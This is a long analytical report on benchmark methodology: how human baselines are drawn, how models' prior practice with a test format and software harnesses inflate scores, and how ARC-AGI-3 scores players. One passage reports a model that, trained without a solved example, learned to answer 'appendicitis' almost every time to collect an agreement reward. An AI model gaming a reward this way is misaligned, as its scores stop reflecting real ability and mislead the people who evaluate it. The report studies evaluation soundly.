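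One argument for pass marks is that people who misunderstood the task, or clicked at random to get paid, give no information about human ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, warns that a poorly prepared or poorly motivated human sample can make the baseline artificially low. Readers may then overestimate the risk from a model.

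Teams have good reason to exclude random clickers, but less reason to exclude everybody who struggles with the instructions. If a model misreads the instructions, its wrong answers usually still count towards its score, so a team that removes people for the same mistake holds the model to a stricter standard. Whether this is fair depends on whether the team claims the model is better than people who understood the task or better than people recruited online.

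Quizzes reduce the problem but don't remove it. A demanding quiz also selects for careful reading and memory, which probably help on the test. Unlimited tries keep more people in, but some will give up. In studies that compare groups of people, researchers can at least make the selection affect every group alike. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did this by first screening out people who failed its comprehension check twice, and only then assigning the rest to conditions. This doesn't work for a comparison with an AI system, because only the people are screened.

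It is more useful to measure how excluding people affects the results. In their second experiment, Russin and colleagues excluded 18 people who had answered at chance level, 17 of them from the harder condition. Because these people had finished the test, the researchers could repeat the main analyses with them included. The differences between the conditions remained significant.

When a failed quiz ends the session, a benchmark team can't find out how the excluded people would have scored. The team can avoid this by letting everybody take the scored items and recording who passed the quiz. It can then report one average for all participants and another for those who understood the task. The team has to pay participants more in total, but it can measure the difference in scores instead of relying on the formula's assumed correlation.

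## How much practice with the format have the models already had?

People in a baseline study usually get a few dozen practice items at most. Nobody outside the developer knows the equivalent number for most models, because developers rarely publish their training data. Researchers therefore have to estimate it indirectly. They can give every model the same extra training and see which models lose their advantage, change a test's format and see which scores fall, or look for signs in a model's reasoning that it recognises the test.

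### How a model becomes familiar with a format

A model can learn a test's format during training or while taking the test, and a harness can provide some of the same help.

| Route | What happens | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which may include exam questions and discussions of a benchmark | Years of reading, including some past papers |
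| Instruction tuning | The developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, some of them from benchmarks' own training sets | A preparation course with model answers |
| Synthetic lookalike tasks | A program or a model invents new items of the same type, and the developer trains the model on checked solutions | A workbook of alternate forms |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model tries problems many times, and training reinforces whatever led to right answers | Practice with right-or-wrong feedback |
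| Training at test time | The system adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) on the test's own items | Learning during the session |
| Examples in the prompt | The model sees a few solved items just before the scored one | Practice items with answers |
| Hand-built harness | Software around the model supplies strategies, memory or tools | A coach's notes, a notebook and a calculator |

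Examples in the prompt are the closest match to human practice items, in both number and kind. But they don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect on the next conversation, whereas a person may still benefit from practice years later.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic tasks are similar to human practice, but can involve far more of it. A harness is the least like practice, because the model learns nothing from it. In pretraining, Google and Meta tried different mixtures of text for Gemma and Llama 3, and chose between them partly by how well the resulting models did on benchmarks. This has no good human equivalent, and it means a model can be well prepared for a test even if nobody deliberately added practice questions.

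Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random weights and trains only at test time, for about 20 minutes on a single ARC-AGI puzzle. It solved 20% of one set of puzzles this way. Few AI systems come closer to taking the test without prior practice, although the network's designers knew the format well.

### Training on the test task

Training on the test task means using knowledge of a test's task type during training, without using the test items themselves. A developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data does this even if none of them appears in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much difference it makes in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

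The researchers tested 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or chat. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began around then to mention practices such as mixing instructions and answers into pretraining. Moving the dividing line by a few months made little difference.

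Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers fitted a regression that allows for it:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + ε

C is the computing power used in pretraining. A model can only guess below the point c, and above it accuracy rises at the rate α. r is the score from guessing, and ε is random variation. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same computing power.

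Newer models' advantage over older ones was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned (trained further) all 56 models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained much more from this training than newer ones, as people gain more from a first practice session than from a tenth.

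The prompt for each test also included five solved examples for every model, both before and after fine-tuning. Five examples might be a reasonable warm-up for a person, but they did not remove the newer models' advantage. A person who answered one question a minute for eight hours a day would need about 208 days to get through the 100,000 fine-tuning questions once, and the models went through them three times.

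The researchers also recreated the gap using only older models, by fine-tuning copies of them on the same kinds of data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models' lead over older ones. When both groups received further training, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

#### Had the models learned the format or the answers?

The newer models might simply have seen MMLU's questions and answers online. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage: the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). Both normally use a "cloze" method, in which researchers check which possible answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options.

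They then gave the models the same questions in MMLU's format, with four lettered options to choose from.

| Benchmark | Gap with the cloze method | Gap with multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

A large gap between newer and older models appeared when the researchers changed the same questions from the cloze method to multiple choice. If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage with the cloze method too. When the researchers did the reverse and switched MMLU to the cloze method, the gap nearly vanished. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions than older ones with the same computing power, but did not seem to know more.

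The training material fits this explanation. The multiple-choice training set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, which would teach a model little of the general knowledge that MMLU tests (Wang and Heckel, 2026, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*).

The maths result is harder to interpret because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not put GSM8K's problems into another format, so they can't separate familiarity with word problems from skill at solving them. A model that has practised on 600,000 maths problems may well be better at maths. If so, some of the 19 points should count when the claim is about how well the model does maths, though they would still be misleading about how efficiently it learns.

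The researchers don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared and which the organisers let everyone do instead of banning it. They similarly propose giving every model the same ample preparation before the test. This makes models comparable with one another, but even more practised than the people in most human baselines.

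Models' prior practice with the format may not matter much on a multiple-choice exam, because many adults have also taken them for years. It is a bigger problem for grid puzzles, which most people have never seen.

### Do newer models show the same effect?

The newest models in that study date from mid-2024 and are very weak by current standards. The researchers found similar results for 36 models with instruction or chat training, but their method requires retraining each model, which outsiders often can't do with the strongest systems. It also requires suitable training data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on four different sets of 1,000 maths problems, its score on the same test varied by more than 16 points.

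Wang and Heckel therefore developed a method that needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example until it has learned what an answer should look like. It then trains on the test's own questions without seeing the correct answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the training rewards whichever answer comes up most often.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and to versions that other teams had trained further to reason better. In the published results, these versions beat the original 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 27 percentage points. Once every model had gone through the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. One exception was a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model. It kept a consistent lead, apparently because its extra training had taught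 it something that practice with the test could not.

The preparation could have taught the models the particular questions, so Wang and Heckel also trained them on one half of a test and compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were very close, so memory of specific questions is unlikely to explain the improvement. But this doesn't show that the models improved only because they were more familiar with the format. Each model made about 38,000 attempts at questions during the second stage, by a rough calculation from the training settings. Some models may have become better at maths, just as some people learn more before they retake a knowledge test.

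The method also made a large difference on a medical test in which models diagnosed patients from their history, examination findings, laboratory results and scan reports. Google's Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9%, worse than random guessing, to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, improved from 69.4% to 86%. Two small Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors.

The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, so only the models had practice on the test's own cases. But doctors read such records for a living, and the unprepared models may have been new to the task. The result is good evidence that the models' first scores were too low, but weaker evidence that they diagnose as well as doctors with the same preparation.

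One model needed the single solved example on the medical test. When Wang and Heckel left it out, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because giving the same answer every time earned the reward for agreement. People can also practise a mistaken approach, as participants without feedback did in the Czech experiment on spotting AI text.

### Signs of practice on grid puzzles

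ARC-AGI's designers tried to make practice useless by giving every puzzle a different rule and keeping the final test puzzles private. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a way around both protections. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats. After millions of such puzzles, a private test puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already solved.

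Competition teams have openly given their models practice with the format. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize contest, trained a small model on large numbers of synthetic puzzles and trained it again at test time. The team scored 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original set. The evidence about the leading commercial models is less direct.

The best-known evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code unprompted. In the published extract from its reasoning, the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". If it had known the ten colours but not which digit each stood for, it would have guessed both correctly about once in 90 tries.

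The colours are strong evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material before. The colour code is public, so the model could have learned it from a web page about the benchmark, from the public puzzles or from a large set of similar puzzles. A person can learn the colours by reading about the grid editor, but someone who has solved a thousand puzzles also knows what kinds of rule to try. The extract doesn't show whether the model had comparable practice, and it is no evidence that the private puzzles leaked.

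Chollet and colleagues could not determine whether this preparation was deliberate. A researcher could partly measure how much it helped by changing the format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. The same puzzles could use letters instead of digits, or triangular cells instead of square ones. If a model's score fell sharply while people's scores stayed about the same, the model had probably relied on the familiar format. If its score didn't fall, the model might still have learned many rules from similar puzzles, because changing the symbols wouldn't remove that advantage.

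### How much of a score belongs to the harness?

A harness can raise a score without any change to the model's weights. The company Poetiq built one for Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly improves the model's draft answers to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When Chollet and colleagues checked it, accuracy rose from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. Some of the gain may therefore have come from giving the model much more time to think, which an untimed human participant already has.

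The ARC Prize Foundation tested harnesses more directly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on all the public games. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

The foundation's first conclusion is that models can read the game's screen and send valid moves, because the same model almost mastered TR87 with the right strategy. This is convincing for TR87, but one game isn't enough to show that the format is harmless in all the others. The failure on BP35 is also ambiguous, because the harness may have offered the wrong strategy or the model may have been unable to play the game even with a good one.

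The foundation also concludes that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. BP35 supports this, but TR87 fits less well. The harness seems to have helped with TR87 even though the foundation doesn't list it among the three games the builders targeted, so the harness must have contained some advice that applies more widely.

Later harnesses have produced large gains across many games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that requires the model to write down a prediction with every batch of moves, so that each batch tests an idea about the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that has the model write the game's rules as a program, check it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026)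 reports GPT-6 Astra's score with a harness that OpenAI built.

| Model and test | Comparison score | With the harness named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, variant of TR87 | 0% | 97.1% (harness tested by the foundation) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BP35 | 0% | 0% (same harness) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 85.1% (*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 95.4% (Zeng and colleagues) |
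| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% (foundation's standard harness) | 99.9% (OpenAI's harness) |

The scores on public games need the most caution. These games are easier than the private ones, and harness builders can study them beforehand. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues also reran any game on which a model had scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score, so the reruns could only raise the reported scores.

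Even so, the harness results are evidence about the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weights when it scored 13.3% as when it scored 95.4%, so the lower score badly understated what it could do with support. Advice to write down predictions and test them gives a player a strategy that would help with almost any unfamiliar game. But it goes well beyond explaining the controls, and the people in the foundation's baseline got no such coaching.

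Some parts of a harness only give a model abilities that people already have. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A person can remember the last few moves without help, so the notes make the comparison fairer. Advice about what the coloured blocks usually mean would instead be coaching. Teams that publish a harness score should therefore say what the harness stores, what it calculates and what its builders wrote into it.

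### When the format handicaps the model

People see the games in ARC-AGI-3 as coloured pictures. A model may instead receive the screen as a 64 by 64 grid of integers, and it then has to work out which cells belong to the same object.

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) tested how much this matters by giving Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in four forms.

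| What the model received | Moves used |
|---|---|
| The grid as integers | 200–300, without finishing the level |
| The same screen as a picture | 12–24 |
| The picture and a description of the layout | 12 |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6 |

The human baseline for this level is about 10 moves. The first result alone would make the model look hopeless at the game, but the last suggests it is better than most people.

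The switch from integers to a picture is the clearest evidence that format hurts performance, because both contain the same information. The description of the layout gives the model help that human players don't get. On a harder level of the same game, the model ran out of moves with screenshots alone, then finished in six moves after a briefing. Banwait takes this as evidence that the model could plan well but had misread the screen. However, the briefing also explained what the objects did and how the game worked, which is much of what players are supposed to discover. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model had misread the screen or failed to work out the rules.

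The four-way comparison also used one model, one level and a single trial for each form, so the exact numbers are not reliable. Banwait's larger runs suggest a much smaller effect. An agent built on an open model scored 63.5% on the 25 public games with an automatic briefing and an annotated map of the screen, and 59.4% without them. In both runs it could write code to analyse the grid, which may have removed most of the handicap. Each score came from a single run, and other settings may have differed between the two.

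Banwait's results are compatible with the foundation's view that a model with the right strategy can play using the existing format. But the format could still make the game harder, just as Roman numerals make long division harder even for someone with the right method. To measure how much harder, a researcher could give some people the 4,096 integers instead of the picture. If they also needed hundreds of moves, comparing a person who sees the picture with a model that gets the numbers would be weak evidence of which is better at discovering rules.

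Pictures can cause trouble for models too, as o3's wrong grids in the study by Beger and colleagues suggest. Researchers therefore have to test which format suits a particular model rather than assume it is the one that suits people.

#### Facts that a model knows in only one format

Format can also affect how models answer simple factual questions. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) studied when two versions of OLMo learned 230 facts, such as the capital of France. OLMo's developers publish saved copies of the model from throughout its training. The researchers asked about each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

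If a model stores each fact independently of the format, then once it can complete "The capital of France is" and answer many other multiple-choice questions, it should also be able to pick Paris from a list. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that Elhelo and colleagues could test on the smaller model, the model could not yet produce the fact in the new format when it should have been able to. The figure for the larger model was 50.3%. Some of these facts may have appeared in the new format later.

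Facts that a model had learned to produce, for example by filling in a blank, usually carried over to other formats, but facts that it could only recognise among options often did not carry over to formats in which it had to produce the answer. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate what a model could answer without seeing options, while a low score in an unfamiliar format may understate what the model knows.

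Reasoning before answering reduces the effect of an unfamiliar format. Elhelo and colleagues disabled the parts of a model that supported a fact in one format, and found that the model could largely recover the answer if it reasoned in words first. It seemed to draw on what it had learned in other formats. Current models that reason at length probably lose less from an unfamiliar format than earlier models did when they answered directly. A benchmark team can check this by asking both the model and the people some of the same questions in two formats, and reporting how much each group's score changes.

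## What happens when people and models both meet a game for the first time?

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to give people and models an equal start by building games that neither had seen before. Their human study is unusually large and comes closer than most baselines to comparing how people and models do on a first encounter. But people played several games in a row, and newer models may have seen similar games in training.

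### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 25 public and 110 private. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player makes one move at a time, using some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Players know which controls are available, but nobody tells them what the controls do or how to win.

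The first level is a tutorial that the designers deliberately made easy. In the game ls20, random moves solve it about once in 355 tries. The designers' usual limit for a level was one success in 10,000 random tries.

Later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones. In the game ls20, the player brings a symbol across a map to a matching object and has to transform the symbol on the way (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025). *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that level 2 has refuelling stations that work only once, and that by level 5 the object that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player has to time their route to meet it before running out of energy.

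The tutorial level serves as a practice item, but it comes with no explanation and counts towards the score, though less than any other level. Players learn what the keys do by pressing them, so they get some orientation but still have to discover the rules themselves.

The designers also tried to make outside knowledge useless. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and avoided resemblances to existing video games. To check that the games differed from one another, they asked whether one program could solve two of them with half the code that two separate programs would need. If so, the games were probably too similar.

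### How the foundation tested people

The ARC Prize Foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. Staff prompted players to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Everyone received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models got the same prompt and list of available moves, and neither was told the name of the test. The published prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not that fewer moves earn a higher score. Similarly, people earned a bonus for solving a game regardless of how many moves they took, although some restarted levels to find a shorter solution.

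The foundation gives two figures for the number of participants, 458 from ARC Prize and 486 in *ARC-AGI-3*, and doesn't explain the difference. According to the paper, the foundation excluded people who raced through the games with little effort, so the lower figure may leave out 28 of them. The two counts may also come from different dates, since testing ran three times a week, but this seems less likely because the games had already launched when both documents came out.

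The number of games per person is also unclear. According to the paper, people completed about nine games in a session, but its 2,893 recorded attempts average only six per person. This may be partly because a play counted as an attempt only if it included more than 30 moves, which excluded games that people gave up on sooner.

### How the number of moves becomes a score

ARC Prize divides a player's moves into exploration, which finds out how a game works, and execution, which carries out a plan. The score counts both kinds together. To estimate the cost of exploration, the foundation compares three numbers for each level:

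- Optimal play is an estimate of the fewest moves needed by someone who already understands the game.
- The best first run is the fewest moves that any tested person needed when playing the game for the first time.
- The human baseline is the number of moves used by the median first-time player, counting only people who completed the level.

Suppose five people complete a level in 18, 24, 30, 38 and 60 moves on their first run, and somebody who knows the game can do it in 12, the optimal number. The human baseline is 30. The foundation treats the six-move gap between optimal play and the best first run as the extra moves needed to learn the level.

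That is the lowest figure anyone achieved, and the fastest player may have been lucky. The typical newcomer in this example used 18 more moves than necessary, though some of those may have been clumsy play after the player already understood the rules. For a whole game, the best first run combines the best result on each level, so it may be better than any one person's run.

A system's score for a level depends on how its moves compare with the baseline:

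level score = (human baseline / system's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 would earn 1%. In official runs, however, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, so the lowest score for completing a level is 4%.

The squaring makes the score very sensitive to the choice of baseline. In the example with five people, a system that takes 30 moves matches the typical newcomer and earns 100%. If the baseline had come from practised players who needed 12 moves, the same system would earn 16%.

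The formula doesn't count thinking, so a model can reason for hours between moves, or try out thousands of moves in its own program, without lowering its score. Thinking didn't lower people's scores either, but they had a 30-minute limit.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with six levels, the first level, a tutorial, makes up 1/21 of the score (about 5%) and the last makes up 6/21 (about 29%). A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that fails the last of six levels gets at most 71%.

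#### The 115% cap

A system that uses fewer moves than the baseline can earn more than 100% on a level, up to a limit that *ARC-AGI-3* states inconsistently. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives 115%, so the cap applies after the squaring. A system reaches it by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline.

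The difference affects how far a system can make up for a bad level. If a system earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can use up to 20% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still get 100% for the game under the documented rule, compared with 68% more under the paper's formula.

Under either version of the cap, a score of 100% doesn't quite mean that an AI matched or beat the median human on every level, although ARC Prize says it does.

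#### From the second-best player to the median

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the second-best of ten first-time players set the human baseline, and a level score could not exceed 100%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. On 14 April, the foundation switched to an easier baseline, the median player, and raised the cap, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

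The main reason was luck. In at least one level, players had to choose early on, before they could know which option was better, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. Because the baseline was so tight, one unlucky choice could dominate a player's score. The higher cap addressed a separate complaint that players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

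In the example, the old baseline would be 24 moves and the new one 30. A system that took 30 moves would have earned 64% before the change and 100% after it. The overall effect was much smaller, about half a percentage point for both people and AI. At the time, most models completed few levels, and a new baseline doesn't change the score on a level that a model never finishes.

### What does "100% solvable" mean?

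The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games and contrasts this with the best models' scores at launch, which were below 1%. These percentages measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved completely, and the foundation kept only games that met this condition. The AI figure is one system's average score, after deductions for every unfinished level and wasted move.

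ARC Prize's released results for the 25 public games show that players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35 and two of 12 solved sp80. The private games are harder, so their solve rate is probably lower.

Some people may have failed because they stopped trying. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, ending long before staff asked anyone to finish. People earned $5 for each game they solved, so it made sense to abandon a hard one and look for an easier one. The foundation excluded the people who did this most blatantly, but milder cases probably remain. A more patient group might have solved well over 42%.

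#### How an average player would score

The release also allows an estimate of how people would score under the rules for AI. For each public game, ARC Prize lists how many levels the ten most successful players completed. A player who stops early can't score more than the weighted share of levels they completed. If everyone had played efficiently, and the players missing from the lists had done as well as the lists allow, the average score would be about 64%. The true average must be lower, because many people used more moves than the baseline.

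An AI system that scores 100% has done far better than the average person in the study. A system that scores 60% on the public games is probably at or above that average, although the scale makes it look well below human performance.

#### Who sets the baseline on hard levels

The baseline for a level includes only people who completed it, so the group shrinks as a game gets harder. All ten of the most successful players completed level 1 of sp80, five completed level 4, and only two completed level 6. Level 6 is the last level and has the most weight, and the player used as its median is the slower of the only two people who completed it.

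momom2, a pseudonymous forum writer, objected to this selection and called the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking". (P-hacking is the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.) The charge is too strong. The foundation published its rule for keeping games, and has since released the solve rates that allow anyone to check how much difference the rule makes. But the objection is right that a baseline drawn from successful players is higher than the average person's performance.

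#### How generous the selection rule was

The foundation tried out 414 candidate games and kept 135. If only one person in ten can solve a game, there is still a 26% chance that at least two out of ten players will. Designers also revised and retested games that failed, which gave some another chance to pass. A few games may therefore have passed because two of their players happened to be unusually good. The solve rates of the hardest games would probably drop with new players.

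Such a rule makes sense because a game that nobody can solve might be broken, and a model's failure on it would be meaningless. The rule supports the claim that every game is possible for some people without special training, but not that an ordinary person could solve them all. The released results suggest that hardly anyone could solve them all.

### Were the players really new to the games?

Participants were new to each game they played, but usually not to the format. At most 486 of the 2,893 recorded attempts could have been a participant's first, so at least 83% came from people who had already played another game that day.

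Those people knew how the keys and clicks worked in general. They had learned that the first level is easy, that later levels build on it and that nobody would explain the goal. Someone playing their ninth game may also have picked up habits, such as pressing every key once first.

ARC Prize was stricter about repeats of the same game. During the 2025 preview, more than 1,200 people played early games online, and persistent players eventually found the shortest possible solutions. ARC Prize decided not to use these results as a baseline because some people might have played anonymously before logging in. Excluding the results protects the baseline against memory of a particular game, but not against learning from other games in the series.

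#### Do models carry anything over?

Models seem to start each game afresh. ARC Prize says the notes a model keeps in the foundation's standard harness last "throughout the environment", meaning within one game. This implies that the notes disappear when the game ends, although ARC Prize doesn't say so outright. If they do, a model playing its ninth game, unlike a person, doesn't benefit from having played the first eight.

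However, the public games have been online since March 2026, and three of them since the preview in July 2025, so models trained after that may have become familiar with them or with similar games. Zeng and colleagues report that models whose training data ends before the public release reach at most 30% on the public games in the foundation's basic harness. Later models have scored much higher, but they are also more capable in general, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from familiarity.

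#### How much difference could carry-over make?

The effect would be small if experience with other games helped people only on the first level, which is a tutorial. If that experience halved the number of moves they need there, a model that plays like a complete newcomer would earn 25% on that level instead of 100%. In a game with six levels, this would lower the game's score by less than four percentage points.

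General habits could matter more, because a good way of exploring should help in every game. The designers' checks on novelty make it unlikely that players could reuse the rules of one game in another. If general habits saved people 10% of their moves on every level, the same model would score 81% instead of 100%.

Measuring carry-over requires knowing the order in which people played. ARC Prize describes the released data as step-by-step replays, move counts and solve rates, and doesn't mention session order. Timestamps in the replays might reveal some of the order. But the release covers only the 25 public games, and people also played many of the other candidate games, so most of a person's earlier games would still be missing.

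The foundation presumably has the full records, so it could compare everyone's first game with all the later ones. By a rough calculation, this would detect a difference of about five points in the solve rate, as long as the foundation adjusted for each game's difficulty. Tiredness late in a 90-minute session could hide some of the learning.

### How models' scores have changed

The top score rose from under 1% to 100% in about eight months. The table gives official results. Unlike the standard harness, the provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

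| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% | not given |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | not given |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | not given |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
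| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The July figure comes from The Decoder, and the December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100% by mid-November. The foundation did not use the name "standard harness" at launch, but models could already carry text from one move to the next, so the March scores probably come from a similar setup.

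The adapter scores are arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. Keeping that reasoning can make a large difference, as in the game cd82, which eight of 11 people solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July 2026 no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the game's first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, the model solved all six levels.

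GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down each game's rules in its own compact shorthand and used this to plan its moves. In the standard harness, its medium thinking setting scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000, while its maximum setting scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000. The maximum setting cost less because it finished games in fewer moves.

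Even models' standard scores may now be higher than an average person's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the official test. If the average player could score at most about 64% on the public games, the most they could score on the harder private games is probably lower. This is an inference from the public games, because the foundation hasn't published solve rates for the private ones.

#### Results on the public games

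Independent teams have also reached 100% on the public games, but anyone can study those games beforehand, so these scores are weaker evidence of how well a model plays a game it has never seen.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that shows a model the games as pictures and lets it look back at any earlier screen. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 40.7% on the public games in the official setup and 100% with this harness, completing all 25 games in 7,302 moves, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues had a similar result with a different harness and Claude Fable 5, which scored 99.2% and used 57% as many moves as people. Neither harness included instructions for particular games, so the models still had to work out the rules during play.

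High scores on the public games don't always carry over to hidden ones. Banwait's agent solved 143 of the 183 public levels but scored 16.5% on the hidden games of the foundation's annual competition. Some of the drop may be due to lack of time, because the agent took 8.2 hours to play the 25 public games and the competition allows nine hours for 55 games. But ARC Prize reports that another entrant, whose agent placed third in the competition's first round, also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

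Competition entries have to run offline on a single graphics processor, so their scores should be considered separately, but they have improved just as quickly. Tufa Labs won the first round, which closed at the end of June, with a score of 1.2%. By December it had won the whole competition with 72.6%. The team had worked on these games for over a year, so the score shows how well a system can learn a new game after its builders have prepared it for the format.

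### Human groups in other game benchmarks

Other benchmarks compare models with different kinds of player, and a claim to have reached "human level" means something different in each.

| Benchmark | Human comparison |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Median first-time player among those who completed the level |
| GameWorld | Novice players |
| AI GameStore | Median human player |
| DiG-bench | At least one person solved each game at the first attempt |
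| MazeBench | Median of the top 50 players |

Han and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, run with their harness, beat the human baselines on both GameWorld (34 browser games) and AI GameStore (ten games). GameWorld's baseline is defined by players' experience, and AI GameStore's by rank within a group. A system that beats GameWorld's novices has outplayed people with little practice, and might still lose to someone who has spent a weekend on the game. Beating AI GameStore's median means outplaying at least half of the group, which is more impressive if its members knew the games well.

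Browser games also have the familiarity that ARC-AGI-3 is designed to avoid. Most adults have played something similar and know roughly what arrow keys, lives and score counters do, so a novice at one of these games usually knows the format already. Models have probably also been trained on a lot of text about such games.

DiG-bench and MazeBench have human baselines at opposite extremes. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, one person's success is enough to show that a game is possible, an even looser standard than two out of ten. MazeBench uses its best 50 players, who are likely to be talented and well practised. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, with their harness, solved all 21 public games on DiG-bench and matched the median of the top 50 on MazeBench. The MazeBench result is stronger evidence that a model can compete with skilled players.

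## Should the human group be tested cold, trained first, or prepared as the models are?

How the human group should be prepared depends on what the comparison is meant to show, and the choice can decide whether humans or models do better. In a 2014 image recognition test, one person made fewer errors than the leading program and another made twice as many as the program. The first person had practised on five times as many images as the second.

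### What practice did to three older baselines

#### A thousand kinds of object

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. In its annual contest, a program could name up to five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as an error only if none of them was correct.

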